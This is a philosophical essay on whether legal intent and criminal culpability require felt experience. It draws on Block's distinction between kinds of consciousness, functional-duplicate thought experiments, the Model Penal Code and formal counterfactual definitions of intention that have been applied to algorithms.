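# Legal Intent and Culpability Without Felt Experience

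## Functional states, felt experience and the guilty mind

A crime usually consists of a prohibited act and an accompanying state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Because of this mental element, the same injury can lead to a murder charge in one case and no charge in another. For example, a roofer may be working above a busy street when a slate falls and kills a man on the pavement. In one version, the roofer recognised the man as an old enemy, waited until he stood directly below and pushed the slate over the edge. In the other, the roofer had tested the slate and found it sound, but it broke when he put his weight on it. The slate, the fall and the death are the same in both versions, so the difference between murder and accident must lie in the roofer himself.

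The killer chose a target, predicted where the slate would land and timed his push, and he would have held back if the man had crossed the road. He probably also felt something, such as hatred, tension as he waited or relief afterwards. Planning and feeling occur together so regularly in human beings that courts seldom have to ask which of them guilt depends on. This may not hold for other agents. A company can plan and foresee, but few people think it feels anything. An AI system may also plan and foresee without feeling anything.

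### Feeling, access and ability

Using the word "conscious" for both functional states and felt experience obscures the difference between them. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) called consciousness a mongrel concept and distinguished two of its meanings.

A mental state is felt, or phenomenally conscious, if there is something it is like to be in it. Someone who stubs a toe hops, swears and checks for blood, and also feels pain. Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only point to it with synonyms and examples. His examples include thoughts, desires and emotions as well as sensations such as pain, so on his view there may be something it is like to want someone dead.

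Access consciousness means that information is available for use across a mind. Block defines a state as access-conscious when its content is ready to be used as a premise in reasoning, to guide action rationally and to guide speech. He does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have such states. In his example, you are absorbed in a conversation while a pneumatic drill runs outside the window, and at noon you suddenly realise that it has been running for some time. On Block's reading, you felt the noise all along but could not do anything with it, such as complain or shut the window, until noon.

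A functional capacity is an ability identified by what triggers it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it produces. For example, seeing a junction triggers a commuter's knowledge of the way home, which combines with the wish to be home and leads the commuter to turn left. Access consciousness is functional in this sense, since a state is access-conscious because of the role its content plays in the whole system. Block denies that felt experience is functional, and he knows that this is the controversial part of his view. Functionalists, who hold that mental states are a matter of causal relations among inputs, inner states and behaviour, think that an account of what a feeling does leaves nothing out.

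The word "conscious" has other everyday uses. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, add self-consciousness, the capacity to think of oneself as oneself, and "creature consciousness", which is roughly not being asleep or knocked out. A witness who testifies that the driver was conscious after the crash normally means only that the driver was awake.

### The functional duplicate

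Real cases rarely show which kind of consciousness matters, because the kinds tend to fail together. Block's main example is blindsight. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet some of them guess well above chance whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They do not use this information spontaneously, and many writers concluded that felt experience makes information usable. Block replied that these patients lack access as well as feeling, so the lack of access alone could explain the failure. Courts face the same difficulty with a sleepwalker who injures someone. He presumably feels little or nothing of what he does, and he also cannot weigh it against his plans and values, so his acquittal does not show which lack excused him.

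Separating the roles of function and feeling requires a case in which one varies and the other stays fixed. Block describes a limited case, "superblindsight", in which an imaginary patient learns to prompt his own guesses and so comes to know that there is a line in his blind field without any visual experience of it. The extreme case is a functional duplicate, an imagined being that works exactly as a human being does and can plan, foresee, weigh reasons, hold back and explain itself, but feels nothing. If the duplicate waits on the roof for its enemy and pushes the slate, any remaining reluctance to call the killing murder has to come from the missing feeling.

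Philosophers usually call such a being a zombie, and they disagree about whether the idea makes sense. The strict version is an atom-for-atom copy of a person, because philosophers introduced the idea to refute physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical. If such a copy could exist without experience, the physical facts do not settle who feels what. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 16% of the 1,610 philosophers who answered the question on zombies in 2020 leaned towards calling them inconceivable, 37% towards conceivable but not possible, and 24% towards possible. Another 24% gave some other answer.

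Robert Kirk, in *Zapping the Zombies*, sides with the 16%, although he argued the opposite in the 1970s. If a zombie twin's body does everything a person's body does, then whatever the twin lacks must have no effects, or its absence would show. But people attend to their experiences and compare them, as when they decide that they prefer one wine to another. Comparing requires storing and retrieving information, which are causal processes, so a thing with no effects cannot take part in them. Kirk also rejects the idea that the body could do the comparing on behalf of such inert feelings. He imagines a twin whose visual processing also projects moving pictures onto the soles of his feet, exactly matching what his eyes take in. The twin never notices the pictures, and nobody would say that his thoughts are about them. Kirk sees no reason why thoughts should be any more about inert feelings.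 David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, answers that people are directly acquainted with their experiences and that acquaintance needs no causal influence.

Kirk's argument applies to the physical duplicate. If a functional duplicate is made of different material, what it lacks may still have effects in us. Block compares this to a computer that runs on water. An electrical computer might carry out the same computations without water, but the water in the hydraulic one still has a function. Human feelings could likewise have effects that something unfelt produces in the duplicate, although Block thinks too little is known about experience to judge whether any substitute could produce them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, many physicalists accept that a merely functional duplicate might lack experience.

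If the duplicate on the roof intends to kill, then feeling is not necessary for intention. Feeling could still play a part in how people form intentions.

For functionalists about experience, the duplicate remains impossible because anything with all the abilities would also have the feelings. About a third of the philosophers who answered the survey's question on consciousness leaned towards functionalism, more than towards any other view listed. Functionalists can still use the duplicate to check a legal definition, by asking whether each clause mentions an ability or a feeling.

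### Systems built differently

A duplicate roofer has human functional capacities by definition. A company or an AI model has only some of them and lacks the human makeup, and nobody can stipulate which ones it has. So even if the duplicate intends to kill, it doesn't follow that a trading program intends to mislead other traders when its orders do so. Someone would first have to show that the program represents the effect on those traders, selects its orders because of that effect and would choose differently if it couldn't achieve that effect.

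The inference also fails in the other direction, because a correct verdict that a given machine cannot be guilty leaves open whether guilt requires experience. In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), Gless, Silverman and Weigend judged robots unsuitable for criminal punishment, mainly because robots cannot conceive of themselves as morally responsible and cannot understand retribution. Both reasons appear to concern missing abilities. A functional duplicate could discuss retribution as well as any defendant, so these reasons would not obviously exempt it, and they might stop exempting robots once robots acquire the abilities. Someone might reply that real understanding requires feeling, but that needs a separate argument.

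Unlike the duplicate, a machine can't simply be assumed to lack feeling. In the PhilPeople survey, 3% of respondents leaned towards thinking that some AI systems of 2020 were conscious, and 39% leaned towards thinking that some future ones would be.

### What the prosecution has to prove

American lawyers commonly start from the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The Code is not law, but England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions the Code influenced. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* sets out the Code's four levels of culpability in nearly the same words.

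The general provisions in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* first require a voluntary act, or a failure to do something that the person was physically able to do. Voluntary acts do not include reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, conduct under hypnosis, or any other movement that is not a product of the person's "effort or determination". If a seizure jerks the roofer's leg and the leg knocks a slate off the roof, the inquiry ends because he did not act voluntarily. Habitual acts do count as voluntary, so a roofer who has been tossing scraps over his shoulder all morning without thinking about it acts voluntarily each time.

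The next element is mental, and it has four possible levels. The roofer acts purposely when it is his "conscious object" to cause the death, as when he aims at his enemy. He acts knowingly when he is aware that death is practically certain to follow, whether or not he wants it. For example, he might tip a pallet of broken slates onto a crowded pavement to clear the roof before an inspection, wishing nobody harm but knowing that the slates will almost certainly kill someone.

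Recklessness involves a risk rather than a near-certainty. The roofer is reckless if he throws a slate over the edge without looking, aware that people pass every few minutes. The definition requires him to consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. If he leaves loose slates stacked at the edge on a windy day and never thinks about the street below, he is negligent, provided that he should have been aware of the risk and that his failure to perceive it grossly departs from reasonable care. The roofer whose tested slate broke under him fits none of the four descriptions, so his case is purely an accident.

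The levels are ranked, so proof of a higher one also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no level, the prosecution must show at least recklessness. Minor offences called violations, and some offences outside the Code, may require no mental element.

Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Model Penal Code's four culpability terms were meant to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The older words suggest spite, but the new definitions name no emotion, except perhaps in the clause saying that a person acts purposely if he "hopes" that some circumstance exists. They refer to awareness, conscious objects and conscious disregard. Whether "conscious" here means felt or merely accessible is a separate question.

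Negligence is already hard to reconcile with the idea that guilt requires a felt attitude towards the harm. The roofer who negligently lets a slate fall has no attitude towards the risk, felt or unfelt, and is at fault because he missed it. Someone who thinks guilt requires feeling could reply that only a creature with feelings can be at fault for missing something. But that is a claim about what kind of being can be guilty, not about what went through the roofer's mind when the slate fell.

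### Three meanings of "functional"

Writers who call intent or guilt "functional" may be making any of three claims. So far the word has referred to causal role. In this sense, an agent intends a death if it has a state that does what intentions do, which is to select means, adjust to obstacles, and end when the goal is reached or abandoned. Determining whether an agent has such a state requires examining the agent. The debate over whether guilt requires experience is mainly about this meaning.

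Lawyers can also treat intent as a tool for allocating responsibility and define it to suit that purpose. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not, and "person" includes corporations where relevant. *Forms of Robot Liability* makes a similar proposal. It rejects the criminal punishment of robots, for the present, as neither conceptually coherent nor practically feasible, but accepts that corporate responsibility could in principle be extended to harm done by robots that a corporation controls and that operate for its benefit. A legislature could enact this extension without learning anything new about how robots work internally.

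The German criminal law theorist Günther Jakobs treats guilt as something a society ascribes in order to keep its norms stable. *Imputation in Criminal Law and the Conditions for Norm Validity* starts from the idea that a society could always have been organised differently, so the norms that give it its identity need a guarantee. Punishing a breach provides that guarantee by confirming that the norm still holds. Facts about the world have no alternative and need no such support. Jakobs uses this difference to explain why carelessness that comes from a mistake deserves a lighter sanction than carelessness that comes from indifference. When a roofer misjudges where a slate will land, the fall itself presumably exposes the mistake, whereas a roofer who does not care where it lands has called the norm itself into question.

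Simmler and Markwalder (2018), in *Guilty Robots?*, show where such reasoning can lead. They hold that blameworthiness is socially constructed but not arbitrary, because it serves a function, and that a robot could become criminally liable if people came to see robots as fit to bear responsibility. They think this neither unrealistic nor unlikely in the future. But guilt then seems to depend as much on the public as on the accused, so a frightened public could make the same act guiltier. Schiemann (2025), reviewing a German collection on the guilt principle, reports one contributor's warning against this step of understanding guilt as a function of what general prevention requires. Stephan Stübinger, in *Nicht ohne meine »Schuld«!*, a critique of Jakobs, remarks that people find it much harder to explain what guilt is than to ascribe it, since they readily blame God, the devil, fate or a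 neighbour.

A functional duplicate might count as guilty under all three meanings, but for different reasons. It would be guilty on the causal-role reading because it planned to kill, on the allocation reading if a statute assigned it guilt, and on Jakobs's reading if its act put a norm in doubt. Only the causal-role reading makes its guilt depend on what the duplicate itself can do.

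## Intention

If guilt depends on causal role, the duplicate roofer intends to kill as long as it has a state that does what intentions do. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what intentions do. They mostly had ordinary people in mind, not zombies or machines, so they did not design their accounts to include or exclude agents without felt experience.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word "intention". A roofer who decides on Monday to kill his enemy on Friday has an intention for the future. When he loosens a slate on Friday in order to drop it on the man, he acts with the intention of killing. When he pushes the slate over the edge, he pushes it intentionally. Conradie (2014) calls the theories of Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman the three most influential, and roughly speaking, each starts from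 a different use.

### Plans, reasons and causes

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that people leave incomplete and fill in as they go. Once the roofer has decided on Monday to kill on Friday, his intention leads him to stop asking himself whether to do it. It also rules out conflicting options, such as a Friday job on the other side of town, and prompts him to work out the means, such as which slate to loosen and when the man usually walks past. A wish that the man were dead need not have any of these effects. The roofer could have that wish for years alongside a wish for a quiet life, without giving up either. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman opposed philosophers who reduced intentions to desires and beliefs.

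None of these functions is a feeling. The roofer may feel a surge of resolve on Monday that is gone by Tuesday, but if he still turns down the Friday job, he still intends to kill. A functional duplicate of him would turn down the job too.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) starts from the act rather than the plan. On her account, an act is intentional if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the person's reason, applies to it. The question applies if a roofer, asked why he is pushing a slate, answers "to hit that man", but not if he answers that he didn't know he was pushing it. Anscombe also accepts "no particular reason" as an answer, because she allows that people do some idle things, such as doodling, intentionally but without any further end.

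The answers form a chain. The roofer moves his arm to push the slate, pushes the slate to hit the man, and hits the man to kill him. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that this order reverses the agent's own reasoning, which starts from the end and works back to the means. Thompson also retells Anscombe's story of a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what is in the basket. If either list does not match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. An intention resembles the shopper's list because the agent tries to make the world fit it.

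Anscombe comes closer than Bratman to requiring something inner, because she thinks that agents know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. An entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an immediate awareness of one's activity and its goals. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Notes to Action*, report Yu's reply to the idea that such awareness depends on bodily feeling, particularly proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Citing people with impaired proprioception, Yu suggested that agency needs this sense at most in order to be fluid. Those people still have other experiences, so their case does not show that agency is possible without any feeling. But Anscombe requires knowledge rather than feeling. She also appears not to treat intention as a separate mental state, in which case there would be no such state to be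 felt or unfelt.

In a 1963 essay, Davidson explained the intention with which someone acts by what he called a primary reason, which pairs a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind with a belief that the act is of that kind. The roofer wants his enemy dead and believes that pushing the slate will kill him, and on Davidson's view this pair causes the push. The attitude may be a craving, a sense of duty or a business policy, so a hired killer who feels nothing about his victim also has a primary reason. Davidson later accepted that he had left out intentions that nobody has begun to act on, such as the intention to review a book one has not opened.

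A belief and a desire can also cause a movement without making it intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, retell Davidson's example of a climber whose companion has fallen and hangs from the rope that joins them. The climber knows he could save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. His wish to be safe and his belief about the rope caused his hand to open, but he let go by accident. For an act to be intentional, the belief and desire have to cause it through a decision rather than through nerves. The climber's agitation is the only strong feeling in the story, and it prevents the act from being intentional. A duplicate climber whose grip failed through some unfelt equivalent of nerves would also have let go by accident.

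### Removing the reason to act

Halpern, a computer scientist, and Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist, turned the idea of acting for a reason into something one can calculate. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

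The same reasoning applies to a man who bombs a plane to collect the insurance. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, the bomb costs him 10, and he counts the crew's deaths as a loss of 20. Bombing the plane is then worth 100 − 10 − 20 = 70 to him and doing nothing is worth 0, so he bombs it.

We can test whether he intends the payout by supposing that he will receive it whatever he does. Doing nothing is then worth 100 and bombing is still worth 70, so he stays at home. The payout was his reason for bombing, so he intends it. If instead the crew will die whatever he does, doing nothing is worth −20 and bombing 70, so he goes ahead. The deaths gave him no reason to act, so by this test he does not intend them.

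| What will happen anyway | Value of bombing | Value of doing nothing | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 70 | 0 | Bombs the plane |
| The payout | 70 | 100 | Stays at home |
| The crew's deaths | 70 | −20 | Bombs the plane |
| The plane's destruction, with the crew aboard | 70 | 80 | Stays at home |
| Both the payout and the deaths | 70 | 80 | Stays at home |

If someone else is going to destroy the plane, the payout and the deaths will both follow without his help, so he stays at home. He therefore intends the plane's destruction as a means to the money.

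The last row of the table shows why the definition needs a further clause. Guaranteeing the payout alone removes his reason to act, and guaranteeing the payout and the deaths together also removes it, which might suggest that he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rule this out by requiring the set of outcomes to be minimal, meaning that guaranteeing only part of it would not remove the reason.

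They test sets of outcomes rather than single ones because people often act for several reasons at once. Suppose that two insurers each pay the bomber 50. If one payment is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 50, which is less than the 70 he gets from bombing, so he still bombs the plane. Neither payment passes the test alone, although he is obviously after the money. If both payments are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 100 and he would not bomb the plane, so the pair passes and he intends each payment as part of it.

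In symbols, let *a* be the act, *EU* the agent's expected utility (the value of each possible result to the agent, weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is), and *REF(a)* the alternatives with which one compares the act. The agent intends to affect an outcome *O* by doing *a* if *O* belongs to some set *O′* for which

$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a' \text{ with } O' \text{ fixed as it would be under } a)$$

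and no smaller part of *O′* satisfies the same condition.

This condition identifies what the agent is trying to influence, but not which result the agent wants. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient is trying to influence whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends the best possible result. Ward and colleagues found that this addition can give the wrong answer. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and scores points when the user watches. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its best score, but its recommendations don't affect whether this happens. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep and does not intend the ordinary watching that explains its choice of videos.

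They fix this by guaranteeing the outcome only in circumstances where the act would cause it. In another of their examples, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield by choosing a direction at random, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he did.

Under both definitions, intention depends on the agent's own beliefs. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and he becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not intend this killing, because he did not know who the pedestrian was and did not want to hit anyone on the way.

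The calculation does not depend on feeling. The bomber's 20 may represent a pang of remorse or just a preference for leaving the crew alive when that requires little sacrifice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do mention emotional upheaval, but as one of the burdens of acting differently, which can make an agent less blameworthy for not doing so.

### Where the test goes wrong

Whether the bomber intends the deaths can depend on how one divides up events. The table lists the destruction of the plane and the deaths of the crew separately, but suppose the bomber can only imagine them as a single event, "plane and crew destroyed." If that event will happen anyway, doing nothing is worth 80 and he stays at home, so he now intends the deaths as well as the plane's destruction, even though his act and preferences have not changed.

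Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner met this problem in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model lists the collision and the man's death separately, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model lists only the death, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the coarser model suits people who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This rule is reasonable if investigators can discover which events the agent treats as separate, but it favours killers who draw fine distinctions.

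The choice of comparison also matters. In another of their examples, a student takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could instead have taken a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway. For the bomber, doing nothing is the natural comparison. But when someone chooses between two harmful actions, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each pick the comparison that helps their case.

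The test sometimes misses an obvious aim. Suppose that studying has a value of −1 to a student, good grades have a value of 10, and the job they will get her also has a value of 10. She studies, for a total of 19. If she were certain to get the job anyway, not studying would be worth only 10, so she would still study. If she were certain to get good grades, the job would follow, not studying would be worth 20, and she would stop. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough by itself to change her decision, so the minimality clause excludes the job, although she wants both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by adding a separate item to the model, the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, so that grades become a means to it. The added item is a feeling, but any other benefit of good grades would work, such as winning a bet with her brother.

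By this test, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, though most people would say he only hopes to. In such cases the test may suit criminal law better than ordinary usage does. Ward and colleagues summarise seven requirements that Hal Ashton set out in 2022 for a definition of legal intent that could apply to algorithms. One is that an agent can intend a result it foresees as possible but unlikely. Otherwise, a sniper firing from an extreme distance could plead that he only hoped to hit someone.

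Davidson's climber exposes a different weakness. Letting go was the best option by his own preferences, so a comparison of utilities alone would count it as intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that by the time he let go he had no alternative, and that nobody intends the only thing they can do. This gives the right verdict, but only because whoever built the model had already decided that the climber had no choice. In criminal law, whether there was a voluntary act is a separate question that comes first.

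The test may also be too generous. Ward and colleagues offer a purely behavioural version for AI systems, and acknowledge that it could ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems that adapt to changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the purposeful activity of a spider from intentional action. A spider that stopped spinning when it already had a web might pass the test, but it may have no plan and may never have settled a question. Passing shows that an outcome explains what the agent does, but Bratman's further roles would need separate evidence.

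No court would acquit the bomber for being neutral or even a little sorry about the crew. The test captures direct intent, which is close to "purpose" in the Model Penal Code. A killer who foresees deaths without aiming at them can be guilty on other grounds.

### The objection from aboutness

Everything so far assumes that the agent can think about something. The bomber has to represent the payout, and the roofer has to represent the man on the pavement. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a confusing name because it applies to all thoughts that are about something, including the belief that it is raining, and not just to intentions. Some philosophers think that aboutness comes from felt experience, a view known as phenomenal intentionality. If they are right, the duplicate may have no intentions at all. The argument runs as follows:

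1. To intend something is to be in a state that is about something, such as a man's death.
2. A state is about something only if it is felt, or if it owes its aboutness to states that are felt.
3. A functional duplicate has no felt states, so its other states have nothing to which they could owe their aboutness.
4. So none of its states is about anything, and it intends nothing.

Hardly anyone disputes that intentions are about things, so the main question is whether aboutness depends on feeling. One argument that it does appeals to introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reports that Terence Horgan and John Tienson ask the reader to imagine seeing a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. The experience presents the red as belonging to an object at a certain place in a room, rather than as a bare sensation. Horgan and Tienson also regard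 the feel of conscious thoughts as inseparable from what the thoughts are about. This supports the view that some states are about things because they are felt, but it does not show that unfelt states cannot be about things for some other reason.

A more threatening argument starts from the failure of the main rival theories, which explain aboutness by functional role or by causal links to the environment. A frog flicks its tongue at passing flies, and also at small dark pellets. The causes and effects of the state that triggers the tongue do not seem to settle whether it represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. Woodward argues that theories based purely on functional role cannot explain why our thoughts have definite contents and, more fundamentally, that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. If he is right, this is a serious problem for intent. Louis's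 case depended entirely on whether he represented the man in the road as his uncle, and if a being's states had no definite content, there would be no fact about whether it represented the man that way.

Bourget (2019) writes in *Relational vs adverbial conceptions of phenomenal intentionality* that many people assume functional role and causal links fully explain aboutness, though this assumption is under growing scrutiny. Nobody has worked out a theory of this kind that everyone accepts. Declan Smithies, in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, rejects the argument from aboutness but still calls explaining aboutness without consciousness "a heavy burden".

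Defenders of phenomenal intentionality also have to explain ordinary unfelt beliefs. A person who is thinking about lunch still believes that grass is green. Under John Searle's connection principle, an unconscious state can be about something only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness. Horgan and George Graham say that the state must belong to a network that includes conscious states. On Uriah Kriegel's account, what the state is about depends on how an ideal rational interpreter, who does have experiences, would interpret it.

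Not all of these answers rule out thoughts in the duplicate. On Kriegel's version, the duplicate may have thoughts in a borrowed sense, because an ideal interpreter could presumably read its states as easily as a distracted person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates the mainstream theory as a claim about all actual states. This allows merely possible states that do not depend on feeling, and the duplicate is merely possible. In that form, the theory would count more directly against intentions in real machines, if they feel nothing, than against intentions in zombies. It is also compatible with the view that experience consists in functional role, on which the duplicate would have both feelings and intentions. To rule out intentions in the duplicate, a defender needs the stronger claim that aboutness is impossible without some connection to feeling.

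### Aboutness without belief

Smithies thinks there is evidence against that stronger claim. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed that human vision has two streams, a ventral stream for consciously recognising objects and a dorsal stream for controlling action unconsciously. In the Titchener illusion, people misjudge the size of a coin, but when they reach for it they open their fingers to about the right width. On the two-stream hypothesis, something in the dorsal stream represents the coin's size correctly while the person's experience misrepresents it. This representation is about size because of its role in guiding the hand, and it contributes nothing to the experience.

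A defender could reply that talk of representation in the dorsal stream is only a useful metaphor, as Searle says of unconscious processing that can never become conscious. Smithies answers that scientists should accept the states that their best explanations require. A defender could add that the dorsal stream belongs to a person who has experiences. Smithies mentions honey bees and desert ants, whose perceptual systems presumably guide complex behaviour, although nobody knows whether these insects have experiences. He concludes that aboutness probably does not require feeling, and that such a requirement would not be a conceptual truth in any case, so zombies can have states that are about things.

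Smithies denies that zombies have beliefs or that they reason. It makes sense to ask whether a belief is reasonable, but not whether it is reasonable of the visual system to compute a shape from two retinal images. Smithies explains this difference by arguing that a state can give its owner reasons only if it is conscious or its content is accessible as the content of a felt judgment. His argument is about belief, but it also threatens unfelt intentions, because on Davidson's account nobody acts with an intention without having a belief.

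Smithies's main argument against a functional explanation uses a case about grammar. Suppose a man's language system stores a rule that, if true, would show that Noam Chomsky is mistaken, and the man believes that it would. The rule is connected to his beliefs in a way that inclines him to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but he cannot consciously judge that the rule is true. Smithies thinks that the man would have no reason to draw this conclusion, and that the rule is not a belief, however well connected it is.

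The verdict is plausible, but the man lacks access in Block's sense as well as a feeling, because he cannot state the rule, reflect on it or check it against evidence. Block made the same complaint about blindsight. The duplicate roofer can say that the slate is loose, consider whether it has checked properly and change its mind, so the grammar case does not show that its reasoning is defective. Smithies would answer that rational beliefs must survive critical reflection, that reflection depends on introspection, and that only states connected to consciousness are open to introspection. But the duplicate does something that works exactly like introspection, and whether that counts is the point in dispute.

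Even if Smithies is right about belief, intention may be different. He discusses an academic on a hiring committee who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones but consistently votes as if they were worse. On one of his readings, she does not believe they are worse, and her fault is that her votes fail to follow her beliefs. A tribunal deciding whether she intended to keep foreign applicants out would probably give her votes more weight than her judgments.

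Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, whom Smithies also discusses, are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground, who have sensations, emotions and beliefs about the weather but cannot behave in any way. They may believe that rain is coming and long for it, but it is hard to see what they could intend to do about it, since they have no options to rule out and no means to choose. So no amount of feeling seems to be enough for intention, even if felt judgment is enough for belief.

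### A state with the same role

Even if the objection succeeds and the duplicate has no beliefs or intentions, strictly speaking, it still has states that do nearly everything beliefs and intentions do. David Chalmers calls a belief without its felt part a "pseudobelief" and thinks it plausible that pseudobelief could explain most of what belief explains. He also suggests that philosophers worry less about what belief really is and ask instead which roles they want it to play and which states can play them. Smithies accepts this approach but, unlike Chalmers, thinks felt belief has an important role of its own.

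Criminal courts use intent to distinguish a roofer who dropped a slate on his enemy from one whose slate broke under him, and to judge who is likely to try again. The duplicate's pseudo-intention would serve both purposes. If the duplicate missed its target, for example, it would loosen another slate and try again. Courts also use intent to decide how much blame someone deserves, and one might argue that deserving blame requires feeling. That could be true even if the duplicate had intentions in the fullest sense, because it is a claim about what makes a being blameworthy, not about what intention is.

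Ashton's seven requirements, as Ward and colleagues summarise them, modestly support this reply. They include foreseeing the effects of one's acts, intending the necessary means to one's ends, and being committed to any future acts the result depends on. None of them refers to experience. However, Ashton was writing about algorithms and had little reason to add a condition they might never meet, so the list is weak evidence about what criminal law requires of people.

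Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that someone has a belief if they have enough of a cluster of dispositions, some to behave in certain ways and some to have certain experiences. Smithies infers that on this account it is presumably indeterminate whether zombies believe anything. A jury cannot return an indeterminate verdict, so a legislature that faced such beings would have to decide which dispositions count.

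Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can deny that the duplicate's state has the same role, which is a better answer than insisting on the word "intention". On Bratman's account, intentions exclude conflicting options, and options conflict because of what they are about. If the duplicate's states are about nothing, none of them can conflict with any other, leaving only a mechanism that moves slates.

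The counterfactual test may avoid this problem, because one can apply it to outcomes in the world without first deciding what the agent's states are about. The duplicate waits if the man crosses the road and goes home if he is already dead, which is enough to show that the man's death explains its behaviour. Ward and colleagues warn that such inferences are reliable only if the observer and the agent see the situation in the same way. Louis does not meet this condition, because he does not know that the pedestrian is his uncle. But even his mistake would show up in what he did next. A duplicate Louis who took the dead pedestrian for a stranger would still be disposed to drive on to his uncle's house with the same plan. Behaviour may never reveal whether the duplicate's state is about a man or about all the undetached parts of a man, but it is hard to think of a murder verdict that would depend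 on the difference.

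## Accident, foresight and recklessness

In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". He was explaining why early English law seemed to allow claims for personal violence only when the harm was intentional. Compensation replaced vengeance, and people rarely want revenge on someone who tripped. The dog has no access to the kicker's feelings, but it can notice that the foot swung towards it and perhaps followed when the dog moved away. A functional duplicate's kick would give the dog the same evidence.

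The law professor Stephen Morse opens *Inevitable Mens Rea*, his defence of the guilty-mind requirement, with Holmes's remark. He argues that machines can cause harm but cannot do wrong, because only agents who can act intentionally and respond to reasons deserve blame. He bases blame on these abilities, although he also thinks of responsible people as conscious agents.

Many harmful acts fall between the intended and the accidental. A man who walks through a dark kennel, knowing that dogs are asleep on the floor, does not mean to step on any of them, but if he does, he can hardly call it an accident. How much we blame him depends on how likely he thought he was to step on one.

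### Accidents and mistakes

People often use "accident" and "mistake" interchangeably. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished them in *A Plea for Excuses* (1957) with two stories about donkeys. You and your neighbour keep your donkeys in the same field, and you decide to shoot yours. In the first story, you take careful aim, fire, and then find that you have killed your neighbour's donkey. In the second, you aim at your own donkey, but the animals move as you fire and you hit your neighbour's. Austin leaves the reader to decide how to describe each shooting to the neighbour. Most philosophers have answered that you shot the donkey by mistake in the first story and by accident in the second.

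In the story of the misidentified donkey, the bullet went where you sent it, but you had a false belief about whose donkey it was. In the other story, your beliefs were true when you took aim, but then the donkeys moved. A failure of control can also cause an accident, as when the shooter's finger slips.

Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language philosophy*, tested whether ordinary speakers distinguish "by mistake" from "by accident". They gave 241 people online one story each and asked which phrase described it better. For the misidentified donkey, 96 chose "by mistake" and 22 "by accident". For the donkeys that moved, 65 chose "by mistake" and 58 "by accident", which is no clear preference. The answers differed reliably between the stories, so speakers do distinguish the phrases to some extent. But a court should not infer much from a witness's choice of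 one phrase over the other.

Austin thought excuses reveal the "machinery" of action, because different excuses point to failures in different parts of it. An agent takes in information, appreciates the situation, plans, decides and carries out the decision. Clumsiness is a failure at the last stage. None of these stages is a feeling, and a functional duplicate could fail at any of them.

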